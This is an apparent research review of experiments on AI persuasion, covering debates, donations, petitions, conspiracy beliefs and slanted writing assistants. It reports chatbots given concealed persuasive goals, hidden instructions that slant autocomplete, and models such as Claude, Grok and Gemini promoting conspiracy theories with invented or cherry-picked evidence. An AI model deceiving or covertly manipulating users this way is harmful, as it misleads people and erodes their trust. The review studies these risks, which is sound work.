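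Under these limits the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than when it wrote freely. The coached debaters had trailed it by 4.1 points, so the limits made it about as persuasive as they were. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, rather than from a better understanding of how to persuade people. This result is of little practical help to human debaters, because people who run persuasive chatbots have no reason to slow them down.

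### Does the number of claims explain it?

On this account, length and speed matter because they let the AI make more factual claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

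Participants' ratings also suggest that making the AI write less mainly reduced the information it gave. Ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much, and people found the AI more human-like.

The experiment changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims. The 89% comes from comparing 13 averages, which may differ in many other ways. Adding claims also has diminishing returns, since the AI kept about two thirds of its persuasive effect with a third of the claims. Beyond some point, more claims should add very little, which may be why Chen and colleagues gained nothing from telling newer models to use more facts.

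Even if the number of claims is what matters, Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. The third possibility is more worrying than the first two, because people would mostly not be responding to reasons. Counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than counting all of them, which fits the third explanation. Other researchers will find it hard to investigate further, because the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the work, does not allow most of the transcripts to be shared.

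Liu and colleagues had suggested that confident wording was another cause. In their quiz, Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than human persuaders did, and these words were associated with greater success. But DeepSeek used them even more than Claude and was less persuasive. In the contests with expert humans, the AI used such words less often than its opponents but still won. Confident wording may have helped in a quiz where people were unsure of the answer, but it cannot explain the AI's lead over debaters.

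The older debates fit the volume explanation reasonably well. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote longer texts. Without personal details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human, which is what we would expect if AI is usually more persuasive because its answers are longer. But GPT-4 was also a much older model, so the comparison is only rough.

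If AI leads mainly because it says more, its lead should be smaller over the telephone, where AI and human persuaders speak at roughly the same pace. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, so this is a guess.

### Asking for money

People can give a higher rating on a slider without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers knew the cause and had asked real donors for money. They again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes.

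Each of the 2,888 participants talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, with an AI about something non-political. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what individual donations achieve, because earlier work had found this effective at getting people to act.

Canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (95% range 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking to Claude, but most of the difference came from larger gifts, which averaged about 13 pence more among those who gave.

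To learn how Claude persuaded people, the researchers asked participants to rate their partner on 14 statements about seven techniques, including stirring emotion, getting people to commit themselves step by step, and making a specific plan to give. Claude scored higher on all 14. The ratings therefore probably reflect a general impression that Claude was convincing, and they do little to show which technique worked.

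The canvassers raised some money, so they were a real benchmark. But donors were giving from a small windfall that the study had provided. Giving up part of an unexpected pound is easier than sharing bank details for a monthly donation, which may depend more on whether the donor trusts the person asking.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back. From the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. The table compares the immediate and later effects using only these people's conversations, so the immediate figures differ slightly from those above.

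| Persuader | Effect at once (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | 95% range at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of AI's effect remained. In the Levers experiments, around 40% remained after a month, so the effect seems to keep fading well after most studies stop measuring. AI still led the humans by 1.5 points, but that difference would be hard to notice in any one person.

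Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness or careless answers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained. But we can't tell from this how much of the original 12.9 points was a real change of mind that later wore off, and how much was a passing response to having just heard one side of an argument.

Everyone who returned to the Save the Children experiment about four and a half months after their conversation received a new £1 bonus, whether or not they had given before. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time. The gap between the two was 1.4 pence in Claude's favour, with a range from 2.2 pence in the canvassers' favour to 5.0 pence in Claude's. The conversation therefore produced one larger gift, which may be all a fundraiser needs, but there was no sign that it made people more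 generous to the charity afterwards.

A campaign could respond by talking to people just before they vote or buy, or by talking to them repeatedly. These contests don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, because participants discussed a different issue each time within an experiment. Claude's shrinking lead in the quiz is a reason not to assume they do.

### Signing a petition

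Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, studied political behaviour directly, but did not compare AI with human persuaders. In two experiments, with 8,000 and 9,950 responses, a chatbot tried to get British adults to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. The chatbot was instructed in its system prompt not to reveal this goal, so participants may have thought they were just discussing the issue.

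To sign, participants who said yes had to go to a separate website, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organisation and press a button. Anyone who gave up partway counted as not having signed. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The effects on other actions were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation behind the petition an extra 4.9% of their study bonus, or about eight pence. They also clicked a button slightly more often to raise money for it, but this effect depended on a single petition about child poverty. Claude's appeal for Save the Children had increased donations by more than 20% of the bonus, so the response seems to vary widely with the cause, the model and how people are asked.

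The researchers then checked whether the chatbots that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. For each of the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, they calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasive strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

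These correlations are limited evidence. With only 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is wider with eight points. The correlations also compare chatbots rather than individual participants, so a participant who became keener on a petition may well have been more likely to sign it.

The better evidence comes from comparing the instruction to provide facts about the issue with other instructions. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the two raised signing by almost the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points, respectively). In the second experiment, which compared it with seven other strategies, providing facts changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least.

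| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model free to choose | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan for when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Even the worst strategy worked well at getting people to sign the petition, and the differences between strategies were modest. The choice of strategy mattered far more for attitudes, with effects on support for the petition ranging from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. In the first experiment, chatbots whose users reported learning more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not get more signatures (−0.15).

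This matters for nearly every comparison of persuasive methods that relies on attitudes. The Levers experiments ranked instructions, models and training methods by how much they changed people's attitudes on a slider, and the human–AI contests on policy made their comparisons the same way. A campaign that used such a ranking to collect signatures would have picked the weakest of these eight strategies. Personal information added almost nothing to attitude change, but it might have a larger or smaller effect on action. The donation experiment did measure action, but it compared only Claude and canvassers, and only on donations.

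Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the split. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did. People who have never thought about facial recognition may need information before forming a view, while those who already dislike it have little to learn and need a reason to stop and fill in the form. An experiment that records only attitudes would find almost no effect on the second group, even if the chatbot had got them to sign.

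## Whether AI can spread false beliefs as well as correct them

On most policy questions, nobody can say whether a chatbot that changed someone's mind moved them closer to the truth. Conspiracy theories are a better test because most of them are false. If a chatbot can argue people out of a false theory more easily than into one, AI persuasion might leave people better informed on balance.

### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

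Many psychologists have thought that conspiracy theories meet a need, such as a wish for certainty or belonging, and that facts therefore do little to weaken them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had used facts that were too general. Someone who believes the US government arranged the 11 September 2001 attacks usually has particular reasons, such as the way a building fell, and a standard leaflet may not address them.

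In their experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed data only from participants who leaned towards believing it. The model then answered each participant's evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with it about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

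In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. In the first, 27% of people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers questioned these participants again after ten days and two months and found no sign that the effect had faded. If the 14% who did not respond had all returned to their old beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

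Changes in political opinion were much less durable in the Levers experiments, where more than half of the effect had gone after a month. This may be because people keep hearing arguments from both sides about politics, while few people regularly hear new arguments for a conspiracy theory they believe.

The paper's exact figures call for caution because the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about it in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers posted corrected data in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and they still show belief falling by about 20% and staying lower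 for two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Later work extended the finding to beliefs that matter more in politics. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in these claims more than simply telling them the claims were wrong. Tailoring the argument to the person's values worked no better than tailoring it to the claim.

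The effect seems to come mostly from the facts themselves. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, also attributes the effect mainly to the factual content of the model's replies.

In the 2024 study, those facts were nearly all correct. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. But because the chatbot argued only for the true side, the study cannot show whether truth made it more persuasive. People would have changed their minds in this experiment whether they respond to good evidence or to anything that sounds like evidence.

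### Arguing people into one

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to have a chatbot argue for the false side too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each participant was then randomly assigned a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

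The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The ordinary version argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, so OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference.

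These experiments had no control group. The researchers relied instead on earlier findings that people who chat with an AI about an unrelated topic hardly change their beliefs. If beliefs do shift by a point or two without persuasion, the two effects differ slightly more than they appear to.

The averages also don't show how differently the change was spread across people. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory tended to make many people take it a little more seriously, while arguing against it led a smaller number to drop it. This may be a real advantage for truth, but the scale could explain part of it, because participants started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise.

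In the first experiment, people rated the misleading chatbot more favorably than the one that argued against the theory. They scored its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8, and found it more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose more. The participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them.

If the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants afterwards that it might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low.

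So the damage was reversible, at least within minutes and for people who had just learned of the deception. People misled at home would seldom be corrected so quickly or thoroughly. It would have been unethical to send participants away misinformed, so the researchers could not measure how long a false belief would have lasted without correction. As a result, there is no figure for false beliefs to compare with the two-month figure from 2024.

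### Instructing the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief in conspiracy theories about as much as before, by 11.0 points, but raised it by only 4.6 points. Of the claims it made in favour of conspiracy theories, 5.9% were false, down from 22.8%.

The effect was weaker for two reasons. The model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and these participants' belief fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations, it argued for the theory and raised belief by nearly eight points, 64% of its earlier effect. Refusals and reversals account for somewhat less than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points, and weaker arguments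 account for the rest.

The comparison with the second experiment is imperfect because the samples differed, with an average age of 59 in the second and 48 in the third. But within the third experiment, people were randomly assigned to hear the case for or against the theories, and the case against was more than twice as effective.

The instruction did not stop the chatbot from misleading people, because a selection of true statements can support a false conclusion. For example, a chatbot can truthfully say that a congressional committee concluded in 1979 that President Kennedy's death was probably the result of a conspiracy, but leave out that scientists later rejected the sound recording the committee had relied on. This is called paltering, and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will not catch it. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most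 accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points.

The fourth experiment tested four newer models, which had their normal safeguards and were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
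| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so a company can build a capable model that mostly will not promote conspiracy theories on request. The other three companies' models promoted them readily and had larger effects than GPT-4o. They also wrote about twice as many words per conversation, which fits the finding that AI persuades through how much it can say.

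The experiment gives no sign that making false claims made these models more persuasive. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini, though its share of false claims was about half theirs. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Accuracy and persuasion in the British studies

In the Levers experiments, a large British study of political persuasion, the settings that made chatbots more persuasive often also made their claims less accurate. A plausible explanation is that a model pushed to make more and more factual claims runs out of true ones. If the errors are only a by-product of making more claims, the chatbot would have been just as persuasive with the same number of true ones.

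The contests against expert humans support this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were linked about equally strongly to persuasion. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a persuasive chatbot need not be an inaccurate one.

But participants were hardly more suspicious of chatbots that made a larger share of inaccurate claims. After each conversation, they rated how much they felt the chatbot had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for only about a quarter of one percent of the variation in the ratings. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would make the correlation look weaker than it is, but they would have to be very common to hide a strong one. Participants' feeling of having learned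 a lot was also linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

### Learning which chatbot to trust

People might do better if they could get to know a chatbot over several conversations. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* with questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Over the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

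In experiments that showed participants the correct answer after each conversation, people then followed the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them. After four conversations, these participants had not learned that the always-wrong chatbot was unreliable.

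The questions were hard, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. So participants had little knowledge to check the chatbot against. Chatbots that argued for the truth did have an advantage when participants were already very confident in their answer. A nurse, for example, would probably notice a false claim about nursing but miss one about tax law.

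A chatbot with a good record can still mislead people. In the first experiment, 24 students heard a chatbot argue correctly four times and then argue for a wrong answer. It persuaded them about as well as reliable chatbots persuaded students overall, though this group was very small. Across the experiments, people tended to rely heavily on the chatbot from the start and relied on it less only after seeing that it had been wrong. Being right mostly kept their trust from falling rather than raising it.

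Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Tools for checking the answers may restore some scepticism. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs further in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political leanings made no reliable difference.

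### What people would pass on

Truth did much better when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured what people would say in public. In their fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it.

After the chatbots argued against the theory, the share of people likely to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share likely to post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share likely to post in its favour by about nine points, which could barely be explained by chance, and Gemini produced no clear change. Across conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory changed what people would post about three times as much as arguing for it. The researchers also give a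 ratio of 28 for all conversations, but that figure includes GPT-5.2's refusals, so it mostly reflects the model's behaviour rather than the participants'.

People may be more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If they behave the same way on real platforms, false beliefs from a chatbot would spread less easily from person to person. Those beliefs would also be harder for others to see, since people could become more convinced of a theory without posting about it. But nobody in the experiment published anything, and people do not always do what they say they would.

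### Evidence, or what looks like evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand preferred the hopeful reading of the 2024 study, that people change their minds when someone gives them good enough evidence. The pessimistic reading is that the evidence only has to look good. The near-equal effects in the first two experiments of the sequel support the pessimistic reading, as do the correlation of 0.05 and people's failure to tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one.

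Some of the results that seem to favour the hopeful reading reflect the chatbot's behaviour. When the chatbot was instructed to be accurate, the false side lost ground because the chatbot had fewer convincing arguments for it or changed sides, so participants did not have to detect anything. The chatbot's behaviour may also explain a small result from 2024. About 1% of participants named a true conspiracy theory, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra drug experiments, and the conversation did not reduce their belief. The chatbot may have declined to argue against the facts, and the estimate is extremely uncertain.

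The larger number of very big shifts away from conspiracy theories and people's caution about what they would post are better evidence for the hopeful reading than the corrections are. The corrections show that people did not cling to their new beliefs, but the accurate chatbot always spoke last. None of the four experiments put the accurate conversation before the misleading one, so part of the effect may have come from the order.

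The best evidence that people can judge for themselves comes from the quiz in which they saw the correct answers. They quickly stopped following a chatbot that was usually wrong, but only because they were shown its mistakes. People who ask a chatbot about a recipe or a computer fault get that kind of feedback within the hour, but someone who asks who killed President Kennedy may never get it.

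## Writing suggestions and summaries that shift the user's own view

In most of the experiments so far, a chatbot argued for a position and people could see that it was arguing. A writing assistant only offers to finish people's sentences, and few people would see that as an attempt to persuade them.

Suppose a woman is writing a short essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal. She types "In my view" and pauses. An AI assistant, following an instruction she hasn't seen to favour one side, suggests that it should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. This suggestion comes from a real experiment, described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. She can accept, reword or ignore it. She had been thinking about the families of murder victims, but the sentence is well written and she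 doesn't exactly disagree, so she keeps it and adds a case she remembers from the news. When she gives her opinion in a survey a few minutes later, it is closer to the assistant's side than it would otherwise have been.

### The 2023 experiment

Earlier research had indicated that slanted suggestions can change the restaurant and film reviews people write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such suggestions also change writers' views on a public issue. On a mock-up of Reddit, 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, another third had an assistant that suggested text praising social media, and the rest had one that suggested text criticising it. Both assistants ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

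About a second and a half after a participant paused, a suggestion began to appear letter by letter. The researchers placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, specifying which side the model should take. But the model still tended to support the other side when a participant had argued strongly for it, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

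Independent judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's side. In a survey after the writing, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted the attitudes people reported by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19. The assistants had a larger effect on the views expressed in the posts, about 0.5 standard deviations.

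Haste explains part of the change in the posts. People who finished in under 160 seconds were more affected than those who took four to six minutes, but the slower writers still shifted clearly. Participants also wrote most of their sentences themselves, accepting no suggested words in 63% of them and taking only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

Most people did not notice the slant. Of those whose views agreed with the assistant's suggestions, 10% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose views the suggestions contradicted. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

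These denials prove little because they are self-reports of attitude change. The researchers got more telling evidence by asking participants at the end what they had believed before they started. Their recollections had also shifted, by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for their current views. Some participants therefore seem to have misremembered their old opinions, which makes a change very hard to notice.

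### Four more topics and two kinds of warning

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, which they preregistered by publishing their plans in advance. The journal *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments for testing and then wrote without an assistant. The survey afterwards hid the important question among unrelated ones.

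People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. That equals about 12 points on a 100-point scale, close to the shift Velez and colleagues measured after one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income. The topics and participants differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the effect is not tiny. The list of arguments shifted views less than the assistant did.

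About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their views shifted too. They chose not to accept anything, so they may differ from the control group in other ways. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, opponents of testing made up a larger share of this group than of the control group, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

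In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, a method of extracting gas and oil. GPT-4 gave some of them suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinion weeks earlier, which let them measure how far each person's view changed. The views of people who used the assistant shifted towards its side, while the views of those without it did not change.

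About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

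However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, such as a warning that removed a third of the effect. It needed at least four groups: no assistant, an assistant without a warning, an assistant with a warning beforehand, and an assistant with an explanation afterward. If the groups were equal in size, each had at most about 275 people.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a warning did make a chatbot less persuasive when it argued openly about economics. This difference may arise because people can discount what a chatbot tells them in conversation, while a writer who has worked an idea into her own essay no longer has an outside source to distrust. Nobody has compared the two situations in one experiment.

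How long the shift lasts is also unknown, because the researchers measured attitudes soon after the writing. It may fade within weeks, as the chatbots' effects did in the Levers experiments, or daily use may keep renewing it.

### Why a suggestion would change the writer's mind

The list gave people the arguments without the assistant and shifted their views less. This suggests that the assistant's effect did not come only from people learning from good arguments in the suggestions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, draws only this conclusion. The version titled *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* also attributes part of the effect to people putting the slanted views into their own writing.

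Older psychology research had already found that people who write in favour of a position tend to come to support it more. Psychologists explain this self-persuasion in two main ways. People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and adjust their opinion to fit. Or people without a firm opinion may work out what they think from what they have written, much as they would infer a stranger's opinion from an essay.

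Another possibility is that the suggestions bring some ideas to mind and crowd out others. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated this by interviewing 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. They replayed each person's writing session and paused it at important moments to ask what the person had been thinking.

Many participants described a similar sequence. A suggestion appeared while they were still forming a thought, and they stopped to read it. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, rather than what they thought about the subject, and often kept it just because it wasn't wrong. Finally, they reworded it or added their own experience. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted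 suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because all of these were real problems.

Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything they disliked, but they could only judge the ideas the assistant showed them. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes used their next sentence to argue against it, which kept them on the assistant's topic.

Bhat and colleagues found the same pattern in records of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The median person with an assistant took a quarter of the essay from it but spent only about 10% less time writing, apparently because reading suggestions takes time. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 65% higher.

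Some of this association arises because people's writing influences the suggestions. A model continues what the person has typed, so someone who mentions bullying will get suggestions about bullying. Comparing people by their randomly assigned assistant is more reliable. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about connections with friends and the wider world.

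Writers might also mistake a slanted suggestion for the majority view, because autocomplete often proposes common ways to finish a sentence. Jakesch and colleagues found some support for the related idea that people treat the assistant as an authority. Only 15% of participants whose views it contradicted said that it lacked knowledge or expertise. But participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it, and the researchers did not ask them what they thought other people believed.

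Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team had not designed the experiments to identify one mechanism, and the data cannot separate these explanations. People who accepted no suggestions still changed their views, so copying the model's words is not necessary. But they may have persuaded themselves, since they wrote their own essays after reading slanted ideas. The list does not settle the question either, because people read it once, before they began writing, while the suggestions kept appearing and fitted the sentence they were working on. Researchers could learn more by showing people the same suggestions while they type out a text that takes no side. If attitudes shifted as much as before, writing one's own opinion would not be essential to the effect.

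### Slanted summaries and answers

People only read a summary, so any effect it has on their views can't come from the act of writing. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four that were neutral. Most pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

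The summaries drew only on the results, so the control group had access to the same information. Yet on a six-point scale, a summary of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable, and a summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or eight points on a 100-point scale. People who saw a summary did not spend reliably longer on the page, so they probably read less of the balanced list around it.

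The results were less consistent for other outcomes. Summaries of harms changed what people said they would do and their support for policies by about a third of a point each, while summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on either. Summaries of harms also influenced attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page instead of the middle, but placement made no clear difference for summaries of benefits.

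The setting was also artificial. Participants had not chosen the question, could not click on any result and answered the survey straight afterwards. Half finished the study in less than five minutes. Someone making a real decision might open several links, or might rely on the summary just as much.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a GPT-3.5 chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none, and did not mention the slant. In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most treated it like a search engine, and 81% of the opening messages asked what the subject was.

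In another task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money among four public services. After talking with the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion in this task, so using it was closer to asking for advice than to looking something up.

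On subjects that liberals tend to support, the liberal chatbot moved people no further than the chatbot without instructions, which also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. People who noticed a slant were influenced as much as those who did not. This is consistent with the finding that warnings did not reduce the influence of biased autocomplete, but people who notice a slant may differ from others in many ways.

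### Assistants without an assigned slant

Researchers designed nearly all of these tools to be one-sided. It matters just as much whether the assistants people ordinarily use are slanted enough to have a similar effect.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, using summaries of Seattle's 1919 general strike and the 1968 American student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. According to *AI biases can influence people’s perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read summaries from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. Even accurate GPT-4o summaries with no assigned political framing influenced opinions. In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects "modest" and suggests that they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts, though a study of a single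 reading cannot show whether they do.

The closest evidence on writing assistants concerns how writers appear to others. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the writer's rating of the issue, their notes or their full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their view better.

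Readers who did not know about the AI rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the writers had used it. Most writers had said they would not want this. In a follow-up, warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not change how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help either.

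Röttger and colleagues did not measure whether the writers' own views became more extreme. That could happen if people persuade themselves by writing, or by approving text as their own. Because the assistant exaggerated whatever position the writer already held, it would push people further apart, whereas the slanted assistants in the autocomplete experiments would push them all in the same direction.

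News summaries seem less concerning. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries from web browsers with built-in AI mostly reduced the slant of the original articles. However, some neutral articles received slanted summaries. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. Among neutral articles on immigration, 10% received a left-leaning summary and 2% a right-leaning one.

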